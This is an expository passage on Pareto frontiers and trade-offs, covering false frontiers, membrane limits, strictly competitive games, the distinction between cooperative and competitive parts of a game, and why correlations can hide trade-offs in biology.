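Lotteries don't end the opposition between Ann and Ben. If the options score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10), the frontier of expected scores is the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10). The two scores add up to 10 everywhere on that line, so once Ann and Ben reach it, one loses each expected point that the other gains.

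The improvement also exists only before the coin lands. Afterwards the loser has 0 and would rather have had (4, 4), so the two parties need a way to hold each other to the result. They also have to care about expected scores. Economists define utility functions for choices under risk so that this is true, but if the scores are sums of money, either party might reasonably prefer a certain 4 to an even chance of 10 or nothing.

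If lotteries are ruled out, (4, 4) may be a valuable compromise, but a search that maximizes weighted totals will never find it, because one of the extremes has a higher total whatever the weights. The same is true of the even split between those two projects. Ye and Liu note that multiple-gradient descent, by contrast, can reach the dented parts of a frontier from a suitable starting point.

### False frontiers

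Ann and Ben can also get stuck like Smale's two traders, at a point where no small change helps both but a large one would. Suppose there is a second town to the east, where Ann's favourite site is (20, 0) and Ben's is (22, 0). Each likes the new favourite exactly as much as the old one, and scores a site by its distance to whichever of the two is nearer:

Ann's score = the higher of 100 − x² − y² and 100 − (x − 20)² − y²

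Ben's score = the higher of 100 − (x − 10)² − y² and 100 − (x − 22)² − y²

| Site | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 100 | 0 |
| (5, 0) | 75 | 75 |
| (10, 0) | 0 | 100 |
| (16, 0) | 84 | 64 |
| (20, 0) | 100 | 96 |
| (21, 0) | 99 | 99 |
| (22, 0) | 96 | 100 |

Nothing has changed near (5, 0), so the gradients there are still opposite, Ann and Ben are still locally zero-sum, and the site still passes Smale's second-order test. But moving the building to (21, 0) would give each of them 24 more points. The true frontier runs from (20, 0) to (22, 0), and every site on the old segment is dominated by one of those two endpoints.

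To get there in small steps, they would have to move the building across the line x = 10, where Ann scores at most 0. Emmerich and Deutz call such an obstacle between two local optima a barrier. If Ann and Ben must both agree to every small move, they will stay at (5, 0), and they may conclude that, given their interests, they can gain nothing more together.

Both of Ann's favourites in this example score 100, as do both of Ben's, so neither person has an inferior peak. The false frontier arises because the old favourites are ten units apart and the new ones only two. *Real-valued Evolutionary Multi-modal Multi-objective Optimization by Hill-Valley Clustering* (2020) gives another example, in which two objectives each have only global optima but combining them creates false frontiers.

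Some false frontiers are easier to leave than others. *MOLE* (2022) describes some as potential traps for local search, while others cross into the region from which a search would reach a different frontier. Between (10, 0) and (16, 0), Ann gains when the building moves east and Ben gains when it moves west. A search that accepted Ben's losses and followed this false frontier east would reach (16, 0), beyond which both gain until the building reaches (20, 0).

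Sheftel and colleagues give a way to rule out many false frontiers without following any path. An efficient option must score at least as high on each objective as the other objective's best option does. Otherwise, moving to that best option would be a joint improvement. In the second town, Ann gets 96 at Ben's favourite site and Ben gets 96 at Ann's, so any site that gives either of them less than 96 can't be efficient. This excludes (5, 0), but only for someone who already knows about the second town.

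What counts as a small change may be a matter of convention. In one of Emmerich and Deutz's examples, the options are strings of three binary digits, and a small change alters one digit. No such change is a joint improvement on the string 110, but a change of two or three digits is.

### Limits drawn from known options

A frontier is always relative to a set of options, which in practice may include only those someone has tried. Emmerich and Deutz point out that the solutions that are efficient among those an algorithm has produced so far are a temporary approximation to the full efficient set. Ye and Liu use "Pareto set" to mean the local version by default, because finding the global one is intractable for neural networks. A claim to have reached the Pareto set may therefore mean only that no small change improves every objective.

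Membranes that separate gases show how a limit drawn from known options can move. Engineers want a membrane to have high permeability, which lets gas through quickly, and high selectivity, which lets one gas through much more easily than another. *Advancements in Gas Separation for Energy Applications* (Astorino, De Nardo and colleagues, 2023) recounts how Lloyd Robeson plotted the known polymer membranes in 1991 and found a line that was hard to exceed. The trade-off arises because polymer molecules that pack more tightly separate gases better but let less gas through.

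The line has since moved. A class of fluorine-based polymers helped to redefine it in 2008, according to *Perfluorodioxolane Polymers for Gas Separation Membrane Applications*. Chemists then made polymers with rigid, twisted chains that can't pack tightly. Esposito reports in *Redefining the Robeson upper bounds for CO2/CH4 and CO2/N2 separations* that a series of these polymers lies well above the 2008 limits for separating carbon dioxide from methane and from nitrogen.

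Some of the new polymers fall along a line parallel to the old one. Both axes are logarithmic, so a given percentage increase in permeability reduces selectivity by the same percentage as before, but these polymers are more selective at any given permeability. The old line was not a true limit for polymers, though it described the trade-off among good membranes fairly well.

The plot doesn't show how the new materials age. Astorino and colleagues report that thin films of these polymers can lose more than half their permeability within a few days. If durability counts as a third objective, the new membranes may not dominate the old ones.

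When someone claims that two goals conflict, it helps to ask which options they compared. A trade-off among existing products, or among firms that have yet to adopt a new method, may appear only because the comparison left out better options.

### Three or more objectives

Suppose Cleo, whose ideal is (5, 9), again has a say, so that the efficient sites fill the triangle between the three ideals. Moving the building from (5, 3), which is one of them, to (5, 2) has these effects:

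| Site | Ann | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3) | 66 | 66 | 64 |
| (5, 2) | 71 | 71 | 51 |

Ann and Ben both gain, so they are not opposed at (5, 3), even though that point is on the frontier for the three of them. With three or more objectives, the definition of the frontier guarantees only that a gain for one is a loss for at least one other. Local zero-sumness also holds only for the group as a whole, because the gradients cancel only when all three are combined.

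The same is true of every site inside the triangle. No two people's gradients are exactly opposite there, so any two of the three can gain together while the third loses. Ann and Ben are opposed only along the bottom edge, which was their frontier before Cleo arrived. In *Topology of Pareto sets of strongly convex problems*, Hamada, Hayano and colleagues (2019) credit the triangle result to a 1967 paper by Kuhn. They prove that a wide class of problems has the same structure, in which each edge is the frontier for two of the objectives and each corner is the best option for one.

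The weights also match the efficient options one-to-one. In the site example, the best site for any set of weights is the weighted average of the three ideals. Equal weights give (5, 3), while weights of 7 for Ann, 7 for Ben and 4 for Cleo give (5, 2). But if the three ideals lie on a single line, the triangle collapses to a segment, and different sets of weights can lead to the same site.

Ann and Ben become opposed again if Cleo's score is held fixed, as it is in Miettinen's partial exchange rate. No outcome on the frontier dominates another, so if two of them give Cleo the same score, Ann and Ben can't both prefer the same one.

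Adding an objective can leave the frontier unchanged. Zhen and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the new objective depends only on the existing ones and never falls when they rise. One example is the score of a planner who adds Ann's and Ben's points for each site. The planner still cares which site is chosen. At (2, 0), she and Ben would both gain from a move east, and only Ann would lose.

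### Segments and triangles in biology

The site example also models evolution if we replace the map with a space of body measurements. Each point is then a possible animal, and each ideal is the body that performs one task best, which Sheftel and colleagues call an archetype. Natural selection tends to favour animals on or near the frontier, because better performance at any task raises fitness if performance at the others stays the same. A species' position on the frontier depends on how much each task matters in its habitat.

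Sheftel and colleagues build on earlier work by Shoval and others, which assumed that each task has a single archetype, that performance falls with distance from it, and that the same measure of distance applies to every task. Under these assumptions, the frontier is a line segment for two tasks, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. With three tasks, if an animal lies off the triangle, moving it to the nearest point on the triangle brings it closer to all three archetypes, so only animals on the triangle can be efficient. This holds however many traits biologists measure, so data on dozens of traits may lie close to a triangle.

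As in the site problem, the edges can bend when the tasks weigh the traits differently. Suppose Ann still judges sites by plain distance, but Ben minds a move north-west or south-east from his ideal more than an equal move north-east or south-west. The sites he scores equally then form tilted ellipses, say twice as long as they are wide. The efficient sites form a curve that bends south between the ideals at (0, 0) and (10, 0). The curve is farthest from the straight line at (5, −1.67), where the gap is a sixth of the distance between the ideals.

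Sheftel and colleagues prove that such a curve is part of a hyperbola and that the bend is usually mild. The bend can be large if both tasks depend much more on some combinations of traits than on others, and it disappears if each ellipse has an axis along the line between the archetypes. With three tasks, the frontier is usually a triangle with curved edges, but very elongated ellipses can break it into two, three or four pieces.

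Researchers fitted a curved triangle to the wing shape and body mass of 108 bat species, and it matched the data quite well. This is limited evidence that the bats are on a frontier, because the researchers fitted the curves by hand and many combinations of distance measures would produce the same shape. They also list reasons why a species might not reach its frontier, including chance, too little genetic variation or time, and local peaks in fitness. A species on a local peak is like Ann and Ben at (5, 0) when the second town would suit both better.

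### When almost every option is efficient

As the number of objectives grows, joint improvements become rare even far from any limit. With m gradients at right angles, only one in 2^m small steps improves every objective, and larger changes follow a similar rule. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2021) shows that one of two randomly picked options dominates the other with probability 1/2^(m − 1), assuming that comparisons on different objectives are statistically independent and that there are no ties. This probability is a half for two objectives and 1 in 512 for ten.

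They also counted the efficient options in randomly generated problems, each with ten yes-or-no decisions and therefore 1,024 options. With two objectives, fewer than 5% of the options were efficient. With seven objectives the share was about half, and with twenty it was over 99%.

For almost every option in a problem like the last of these, any change makes at least one objective worse. This doesn't show that the option is a good choice, because an option can be efficient if it is slightly better than its rivals on one objective, even if it is much worse on the other nineteen. Dominance is more common when the objectives are positively correlated and rarer when they are negatively correlated.

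## How this differs from goals opposed in themselves

At (5, 0), Ann wants to move the building west and Ben wants to move it east, so they seem as opposed as two chess players who each want to win. But chess players who care only about the result are opposed from the start, whereas at (5, 5) Ann and Ben both wanted to move the building south. Game theorists have an exact description of the chess players' kind of opposition, which shows how closely Ann and Ben's resembles it.

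### Strictly competitive games

In a two-person game, each player picks a strategy, and the two strategies determine both payoffs. A player may also use a mixed strategy, choosing at random with probabilities the player sets. Zero-sum and constant-sum are conditions on the sum of the payoffs, whereas strict competition is a condition on the players' preferences. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2009), in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, call a game strictly competitive if any change of mixed strategies either leaves both expected payoffs the same or raises one and lowers the other.

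Every constant-sum game meets this condition. Robert Aumann asserted in a 1987 survey that the reverse is also true if we choose suitable units for the payoffs, but he gave no proof, and other writers treated strictly competitive games as a wider class. Adler and colleagues proved Aumann right. In every strictly competitive game with finitely many strategies,

second player's payoff = d − c × first player's payoff,

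where c is a positive number, and c and d are the same for every outcome.

Ann and Ben's scores obey a similar equation near any point on their frontier except the endpoints, but only to first order, and the numbers in it change from point to point. For example, c is 4 at (2, 0) and 1 at (5, 0). In a strictly competitive game, the same pair of numbers works for every outcome.

One of the two proofs by Adler and colleagues is short. The first player's best outcome must be the second player's worst, and vice versa. If the first player's payoffs and the second player's losses are each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the two tables of numbers agree at these two outcomes. Suppose the tables disagree elsewhere, and call the outcome where they differ most X. By mixing the strategies that lead to the best and worst outcomes, the players can give the first player the same expected payoff as at X. The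 second player must then also be indifferent between the mixture and X, so the average difference between the tables under the mixture equals the largest difference. But the mixture sometimes produces the best outcome, where the difference is zero, so the average must be smaller than the largest difference. This contradiction means that the tables agree everywhere.

*Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser, 2024) extends the result to games with infinitely many strategies. It assumes that any mixture of two strategies is itself a strategy, and that each payoff is linear in each player's strategy when the other's is fixed. If the players rank all pairs of strategies in opposite order, then the second player's payoff and the negative of the first player's payoff give the same ranking. By a 1978 theorem of Fishburn and Roberts, one must then equal a positive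 multiple of the other plus a constant.

The linearity assumption fails for Ann and Ben. They rank the sites on the segment between their ideals in exactly opposite order, but no fixed c and d fit their scores, because the scores are curved. They also agree about some lotteries, since both prefer building at (5, 0) to tossing a coin between their ideals. Khan and colleagues warn that opposite rankings of definite outcomes need not carry over to random ones, so inherent opposition has to cover lotteries as well.

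The theorem also applies only to two players. *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer* points out that adding a third player can turn any two-player game into a zero-sum game. If Cleo's score were minus the sum of Ann's and Ben's, the three scores would always add up to zero, but Ann and Ben would still both gain by moving from (5, 5) to (5, 0).

### Nothing to waste and nothing to agree on

If two players' payoffs always lie on one downward-sloping line, every outcome is on the Pareto frontier. Whatever one player loses, the other gains, so no agreement between them can help both.

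For Ann and Ben, the frontier contains only the sites on the segment between their ideals, so most of the places they could put the building would be a mistake from both points of view.

The economist Thomas Schelling described this difference with a diagram like the plots of outcomes above. In Schelling (1980), *The Strategy of Conflict*, all the outcomes of a "pure conflict" lie on a falling line and all those of a pure common interest lie on a rising one. In a "mixed-motive" game, the players agree about at least one pair of outcomes and disagree about at least one other. Ann and Ben's problem is a mixed-motive game. Schelling thought pure conflict was rare even between enemies. He expected it only in a war of complete extermination, since both sides in a war usually want to avoid some kinds of destruction.

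### Four tests

We can tell the two kinds of opposition apart with four questions. In the answers below, we assume that the chess players care only about the result and count a draw as half a win.

| Question | Site | Budget | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can both sides regret an outcome? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can both prefer a sure compromise to a gamble? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can both gain from a looser limit? | Yes | Yes | No |
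| Does one side gain from the other's loss in itself? | No | No | Yes |

Both sides regret an outcome if another available outcome would have been better for both. Ann and Ben would regret building at (5, 5), and the people running the two projects would regret leaving 28 of their 100 units unused. Chess players can regret their own moves, but whatever the result of a game, no other result would have been better for both players.

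The second question is whether both sides can prefer a compromise to a gamble. Ann and Ben do, because each gets 75 points at the midpoint and an expected 50 from a coin toss between their ideals. Tossing a coin for the whole budget gives each project an expected 5 points, compared with 7.07 from an even split. In chess, a player's expected score is half a point from either a draw or a fair coin toss. If the players' interests are strictly opposed and White prefers the draw, Black must prefer the toss. Real players who agree to a draw because both dislike the risk of losing share an interest, so their game isn't purely competitive.

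The same thing can happen when people play for money. Two cautious players might both rather split a $100 pot than toss a coin for it, even though every dollar one wins is a dollar the other loses. *The Role of Attitude Toward Risk in Strictly Competitive Decision-Making Situations* studies games that are zero-sum in money, for players with exponential utility functions, whose attitude to risk doesn't depend on how much money they have. Such a game is also zero-sum in utility only if both players are neutral about risk, or one likes it exactly as much as the other dislikes it.

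Loosening a limit helps both sides if the limit caused their conflict. With 200 units instead of 100, each project can have 100 and score 10. If Ann and Ben were allowed to put up a second building, each could have one at their own ideal spot. More time on the clock might improve both chess players' moves, but it can't improve both players' chances of winning.

When two goals are independent, one side's loss helps the other only if it frees something the other can use. If a fire destroys some of the first project's finished work, the second project gets no extra units, and its score doesn't change. If a flood makes Ann's journey to the building longer, Ben's journey stays the same. In chess, by contrast, White's defeat is Black's victory, even if it frees nothing for Black to use.

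A yes to any of the first three questions rules out inherent opposition, but a no doesn't establish it. When Ann and Ben score sites by plain distance, the coin toss and the midpoint both give them 5 points on average, so the second question no longer distinguishes them from the chess players. They would still both regret (5, 5). The fourth question tests whether the objectives are independent. This is separate from whether they are inherently opposed, because people who resent each other's success can still have interests in common.

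### A fixed stock and a growing one

Dividing a fixed amount of a resource can be zero-sum in the resource without being zero-sum in how well it satisfies those sharing it. People often call a situation zero-sum when they mean only that the total is fixed. In *“Zero Sum,” Framing Games, and Pareto*, the children in a family want more icing and their parent wants more chocolate cake, so a careful cut gives everyone more of what they want from the same cake.

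Eric Drexler applies the distinction to conflicts between nations, companies and individuals in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. He starts with two parties dividing a fixed stock of resources, so whatever one gains, the other loses. He then supposes that each party values resources logarithmically, so every doubling is worth the same, and asks what would happen if new technology, including AI, greatly enlarged the stock.

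The table shows what this assumption implies for two parties who start with half a unit each. Each result is the number of doublings of a party's starting amount, so a loss is negative.

| Total stock | Party gets half | Party gets 90% | Party gets 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.85 | −2.32 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 1.43 | −1.74 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 10.81 | 7.64 |

With a fixed stock, one party can gain only if the other loses. If the stock grows by half, both can gain, but a party that gets only 10% of the total still ends up worse off than before. If the stock grows a thousandfold, even that party ends up far better off.

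Getting 90% instead of half is worth 0.85 doublings in every row. A larger stock doesn't shrink this advantage, but it gives each party more to lose by fighting for it. Suppose a party can accept half the new stock peacefully or try to seize 90%, keeping only its original half unit if it fails. With a total of 1.5 units, the attempt is worthwhile if its chance of failure is below 59%. With 1,000 units, that chance has to be below 8%. Drexler adds that the logarithmic model probably overstates the temptation, since most people would care more about doubling their present income than about doubling an enormous windfall.

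He also says that the parties' interests "remain directly opposed" while the stock is fixed, even with logarithmic values. This is true of definite divisions of the stock but not of gambles over them. If the parties toss a coin to decide who gets 90% of the original stock, each expects to end up 0.74 doublings worse off than with half. Both would rather split the stock evenly than toss, so their goals aren't inherently opposed even when the stock is fixed.

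Growth moves the frontier outward but doesn't remove it. Once the parties have 1,000 units to divide, giving one party more again means giving the other less. The argument also depends on what the parties want. Drexler names relative status as a limit on the alignment he hopes for, and considers the desire for power over others a harder problem.

### Splitting a game into two parts

Most conflicts mix competition and cooperation. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) separates the two in any two-person game by writing each player's payoff as half the sum of the two payoffs, plus or minus half their difference. The first part is the same for both players, so it describes a game they play as a team. The second part is a gain for one player and an equal loss for the other, so it describes a zero-sum game.

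For a site (x, y), this gives

shared part = 75 − (x − 5)² − y²

rival part = 50 − 10x.

Ann's score is the shared part plus the rival part, and Ben's is the shared part minus the rival part. The north–south position affects only the shared part, so they agree about it. The shared part peaks at (5, 0), so a small move from there in any direction leaves it unchanged to first order. A small move east or west then changes only the rival part, and the problem looks like a pure contest. At (2, 0), a small move east raises the shared part at a rate of 6 and lowers the rival part at a rate of 10, so Ann loses 4 points per unit of distance and Ben gains 16.

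This split requires a common unit. If we multiply Ann's scores by 4, the shared part is highest at (2, 0), and that site looks like the pure contest instead. Kalai and Kalai avoid this problem by measuring payoffs in money that the players can transfer to each other.

Their example has two hot-dog vendors, who must each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally. These are the daily profits, with the first vendor's given first:

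| | Second vendor at airport | Second vendor at beach |
|---|---|---|
| First vendor at airport | $120, $40 | $240, $200 |
| First vendor at beach | $600, $80 | $300, $100 |

Each vendor makes more at the beach whatever the other does, so both go there and make $400 between them. If the second vendor went to the airport, the total would rise to $680, but he would make $20 less. None of the other three outcomes is better for both vendors than sharing the beach, so without payments or lotteries they might seem to have no mutual gains left.

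If the vendors can pay each other, each one's shared part is $340, half the highest total they can earn together. In the rival part, both do best at the beach, where the first vendor gains $100 and the second loses $100. Adding the two parts gives $440 for the first vendor and $240 for the second. To reach these amounts, the second vendor goes to the airport, makes $80 and receives $160 from the first. Both end up $140 better off than when they shared the beach.

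*Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011), a longer treatment, turns the rival part into a hypothetical contest in which each player shows how far they could have outplayed the other. The result decides who pays whom. The method needs binding agreements and players who care only about the expected amount of money, so it doesn't apply to every conflict with a shared element. In a chess match, the shared part is half a point whatever happens, so the players have nothing to cooperate on.

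### Envy and the wish to be ahead

Envy reduces the shared part of a conflict and increases the rival part. Suppose Ann and Ben each subtract a fraction e of the other's original points from their own. The shared part is then 1 − e times as large as before, and the rival part is 1 + e times as large. Their favourite sites move apart as e rises:

| Fraction e | Ann's favourite site | Ben's favourite site | Gain to each from moving (5, 5) to (5, 0) |
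|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (10, 0) | 25 |
| 0.5 | (−10, 0) | (20, 0) | 12.5 |
| 0.9 | (−90, 0) | (100, 0) | 2.5 |
| 1 | None | None | 0 |

When e is 0.5, Ann wants to put the building ten units beyond her ideal. Her original score there is 0, which is 100 points below her best, but Ben's is −300. The efficient sites now form a segment three times as long as before, because envy makes Ann and Ben compete over sites that neither would otherwise have considered.

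They still both want to avoid waste. Whenever e is below 1, both gain by moving the building from (5, 5) to (5, 0), though each also gains from the other's misfortune. Envy therefore changes the answer to the fourth question well before the answer to the first. When e reaches 1, Ann wants the building as far west as possible and Ben wants it as far east. Neither cares about its north–south position, and every site on the map is efficient.

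Some people care only about their rank. In *On Strictly Competitive Multi-Player Games*, Brandt, Fischer and Shoham study "ranking games", in which a player's payoff depends only on their position among the players. Suppose the managers of the two projects want only to finish ahead of each other, and value a tie at half a win. They are then as opposed as the chess players. An even split is a tie whether it uses 72 of the 100 units or all of them, so neither manager has any reason to use the remaining 28. A larger budget wouldn't help both of them either.

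Three people who care about rank can still agree on a change. Suppose Ann is first, Ben is second and Cleo is last. If Ann only wants to avoid coming last and Ben only wants to come first, Ann and Ben can swap places, which helps Ben without hurting Ann or Cleo.

### Does the difference matter at the frontier?

Someone might accept this distinction and still object that it makes no difference once two parties have reached the frontier. Whether their goals are independent or opposed, neither can gain there unless the other loses, so each may as well treat the other as an opponent.

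Bargaining is the strongest case for this objection. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) considers two people whose interests are "neither completely opposed nor completely coincident" and who can make threats before they reach an agreement. If they can count on reaching an efficient agreement, their threats only affect which efficient agreement they reach. *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer* concludes that the choice of threats, taken by itself, is as adversarial as a zero-sum game.

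In the site example, suppose Ann and Ben will agree on an efficient site that gives them equal gains over the fallback, the site they would get if their talks failed. If the fallback is (5, 5), they agree on (5, 0), and each gains 25 points. If Ann can change the fallback to (2, 5), they agree on (2, 0), and each again gains 25. The change raises her final score from 75 to 96 and lowers his from 75 to 36. Ann therefore has a reason to make the fallback worse for Ben, even though she doesn't care how he fares.

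Even the way people respond to each other may not reveal whether they could both gain by cooperating. Suppose two people can each pay $1 to give the other $3. Neither pays, because refusing saves each of them $1 whatever the other does. They would also refuse if each dollar paid gave the other person only $1, which would make the game zero-sum. Marris, Gemp and Piliouras (2023), in *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games*, explain the general rule that adding an amount to a player's payoff that depends only on what the others do leaves the game's equilibria (sets of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone) unchanged. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2022), in *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games*, use Moulin and Vial's term "strategically zero-sum" for games that are equivalent to a zero-sum game in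 this strategic sense.

If someone offered an enforceable contract to pay, both people in the first payment game would sign it, because each would end up $2 better off. In the second game, the same contract would leave them both where they started.

Parties on the frontier also respond differently to accidents, gambles and new options. If a contractor lays the foundations at (5, 1) instead of (5, 0), Ann and Ben each lose a point, and both want the mistake corrected. If their fallback is still undecided and a coin toss would make it either (2, 5) or (8, 5), each expects 66 points from the agreement that follows, so both would rather settle on (5, 0) now and have 75. If the town offers to pay for a second building, both will accept. Two people with inherently opposed goals would agree on any of these choices only if both were indifferent.

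Threats also work differently. Ann might threaten to block the building, which would hurt both of them, to get a site closer to her ideal. Schelling argues that threats and promises have no role in a zero-sum game. If a threat would put one player at a disadvantage, that player can ignore it and use the strategy with the best guaranteed result. Deterrence needs some common interest as well as a conflict, so common interests can make extortion possible as well as agreement.

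Two pure conflicts between the same people can together form a mixed one. Schelling notes in passing that two simultaneous pure conflicts leave room for negotiation unless the ratio of one player's gain to the other's loss is the same in both. Suppose Ann and Ben play two games of chess. A win in the first is worth 3 points to Ann and 1 to Ben, and a win in the second is worth 1 to Ann and 3 to Ben. They are strictly opposed in each game. But if Ann wins the first and Ben wins the second, each gets 3 points, and if the results are reversed, each gets only 1.

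## Why correlations do not reveal the trade-off

A correlation across a sample does not reliably show whether two goals trade off. Researchers often look for trade-offs this way, expecting the options, animals or firms that do well on one goal to do badly on the other. But unrelated scores can rank a sample in exactly opposite order, and scores can rise together even when every member of the sample faces a strict trade-off between them.

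### Unrelated scores in opposite order

Suppose Ann and Ben must choose one of ten building plots. Ann now cares only about sunshine and Ben only about quiet, and in their town the two are unrelated. Each gives 10 points to their favourite plot, 9 to the next, and so on:

| Plot | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
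| Ben | 5 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 6 | 3 |

Across all ten plots, the correlation between Ann's and Ben's scores is −0.01. But across the three undominated plots, A, C and F, Ann's score falls from 10 to 8 to 5 while Ben's rises from 5 to 8 to 10.

To work out how many undominated plots to expect, we can read along the table from Ann's favourite. A later plot can't dominate an earlier one, because Ann likes it less. So a plot is undominated exactly when Ben likes it better than every plot before it, which makes it a new record for him. If the two scores are statistically independent and there are no ties, each of the first k plots is equally likely to be Ben's favourite among them. The kth plot therefore sets a record with probability 1/k, and the expected number of undominated plots among N is

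1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N.

The same reasoning works for a third score. Suppose we list the plots in Cleo's order of preference instead. The kth plot is undominated if no earlier plot is better for both Ann and Ben. We expect 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k of the first k plots to be undominated for Ann and Ben. The kth plot is as likely as any other to be one of them, so its chance is that sum divided by k. *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples* (2009) gives this link between records and undominated options for any number of scores.

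| Options | Expected undominated, two scores | Expected undominated, three scores |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 14.3 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 28.8 |

Counts like these go back to *On the distribution of the number of admissible points* (Barndorff-Nielsen and Sobel, 1966), where "admissible" means undominated. *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026) gives an approximation for large N, in which the expected number of undominated options among N options with m scores grows like (ln N)^(m − 1)/(m − 1)!. For two scores this is ln N, so multiplying the number of options by ten adds only about 2.3 undominated ones.

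If Ann and Ben can choose only among these ten plots, their trade-off is real, since no other plot is better than plot C for both of them. But the exact reversal isn't evidence that sunshine makes a plot noisy, because any two scores put the plots in opposite orders once we leave out the dominated ones. One plot could have been both the sunniest and the quietest, and a random set of ten has a one-in-ten chance of containing such a plot.

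The trade-off may also disappear when more options arrive. Among the first 100 plots, we expect about five to be undominated. If another 900 come up for sale, we expect fewer than one of the first 100 to remain undominated.

Selection can distort a sample even when some of the options in it are dominated. Suppose an estate agent shows only plots whose two scores add up to at least 13. Five plots pass, and the correlation between their scores is −0.83, though two of them are dominated. A plot that scores badly for Ann can pass only if it scores well for Ben. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. It can affect any study of survivors, prizewinners or products still on the market.

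With many scores, almost every option is undominated, so removing the dominated ones hardly affects correlations. For 1,000 options and 20 statistically independent scores, the expected number of dominated options is below one, according to a formula from Ilienko and Jin. The correlation between any two scores therefore stays close to zero among the undominated options.

### Trade-offs hidden by unequal resources

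In 1986, the biologists Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong described the opposite problem. In their model, each animal acquires a total amount of resources, T. It puts a fraction B of this into one trait, such as reproduction, and the rest into another, such as survival. The two traits are then

first trait = BT

second trait = (1 − B)T.

For any one animal, this is the budget example with scores proportional to resources, so one more unit for the first trait means one less for the second. But animals differ in T as well as in B. An animal that splits 130 units into 70 and 60 scores higher on both traits than one that splits 70 units into 40 and 30. The second animal doesn't have the resources to reach the first one's outcome.

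The sign of the covariance shows whether the traits tend to rise together across animals. Suppose B and T are statistically independent, with means b and t and standard deviations s and u. The covariance is the average of the traits' product minus the product of their averages.

1. The product of the traits is B(1 − B)T². Its average is (b(1 − b) − s²)(t² + u²).
2. The traits' averages are bt and (1 − b)t, whose product is b(1 − b)t².
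3. Subtracting the second result from the first gives

covariance = b(1 − b)u² − s²(t² + u²).

Differences in acquisition produce the first term, which pushes the covariance up, and differences in allocation produce the second, which pushes it down. If B has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and T has a mean of 100, the results are as follows:

| Standard deviation of T | Covariance | Correlation | Loss to an animal's second trait per unit moved to its first |
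|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100 | −1 | 1 |
| 10 | −76 | −0.60 | 1 |
| 20 | −4 | −0.02 | 1 |
| 30 | +116 | +0.35 | 1 |

Every animal faces the same trade-off in all four rows. Even when the correlation has the right sign, it gives the wrong exchange rate. The two traits have equal variances here, so the correlation equals the slope of the best-fitting line. In the second row, a researcher who used that slope as the exchange rate would estimate a loss of 0.6 units per unit gained, when the true loss is 1.

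*Detecting context dependence in the expression of life history trade-offs* (Bliard, Martin and colleagues, 2024) describes this masking as an ecological version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups disappears or reverses when we pool them. Among animals with the same T, the correlation between the traits is −1. It becomes positive only when we mix animals with different values of T. Similarly, richer households may spend more on both houses and cars, even though money a household spends on a house can't also go toward a car.

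Biologists often summarize the model by saying that the correlation is negative if allocation varies more than acquisition. Since B is a fraction and T is an amount, this makes sense only if we measure each one's spread relative to its mean. In the example, B's standard deviation is 20% of its mean, and the covariance turns positive once T's standard deviation exceeds about 20.4% of its mean. Bliard and colleagues add that the pattern can change if acquisition and allocation depend on each other, for example if animals that find more food devote a larger share of it to breeding.

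### Survival and reproduction in animals

Life-history theory, the part of evolutionary biology that deals with growth, survival and reproduction, predicts that these traits compete for an animal's resources. Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have found little sign of the negative correlations this seems to imply.

Haave-Audet and colleagues (2022) carried out a meta-analysis of 759 estimates from 193 studies of behaviour, survival and reproduction. They found a positive overall correlation between survival and reproduction in the traits that researchers observed, according to Chang, Moiron and colleagues (2024), in *What is the meta-analytic evidence for life-history trade-offs at the genetic level?*

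Chang and colleagues looked for trade-offs in the genes instead. A genetic correlation is negative if the variants that improve one trait tend to worsen the other, and researchers estimate it by comparing relatives or genetic lines. The team collected 1,356 such correlations for wild species, some living in the field and many in laboratories. They expected the correlations between survival and the other traits to be negative.

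| Pairs of traits | Estimates | Studies | Species | Average | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival with another trait | 543 | 58 | 37 | 0.19 | 0.06 to 0.31 |
| Other pairs | 813 | 108 | 82 | 0.11 | −0.13 to 0.34 |

The averages are on a transformed scale, where small values are nearly the same as ordinary correlations. The average for survival and fertility, the pair for which biologists most expect a trade-off, was 0.22. Chang and colleagues had expected positive correlations for the pairs without survival, such as growth and early maturity, so the lack of a clear positive correlation in those pairs does not count as a missing trade-off.

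Results vary widely around the averages. For pairs that include survival, Chang and colleagues estimate that 95% of similar results would fall in a range equivalent to correlations from −0.76 to 0.88. The correlation could therefore be strongly negative in some species and conditions even though the average is positive. When they adjusted for the possibility that less precise studies report larger values, the average also fell to 0.11, with an interval that included zero, although they found little evidence of such a tendency.

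The sample is also skewed towards comfortable conditions. About nine in ten of the survival estimates came from laboratories, where animals can usually eat as much as they like. Chang and colleagues excluded measurements made during starvation or other extreme conditions because these may mostly reflect stress. But a shared budget creates a trade-off only when it runs short, so the exclusion may have removed some of the cases most likely to show one.

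### A masked trade-off or none

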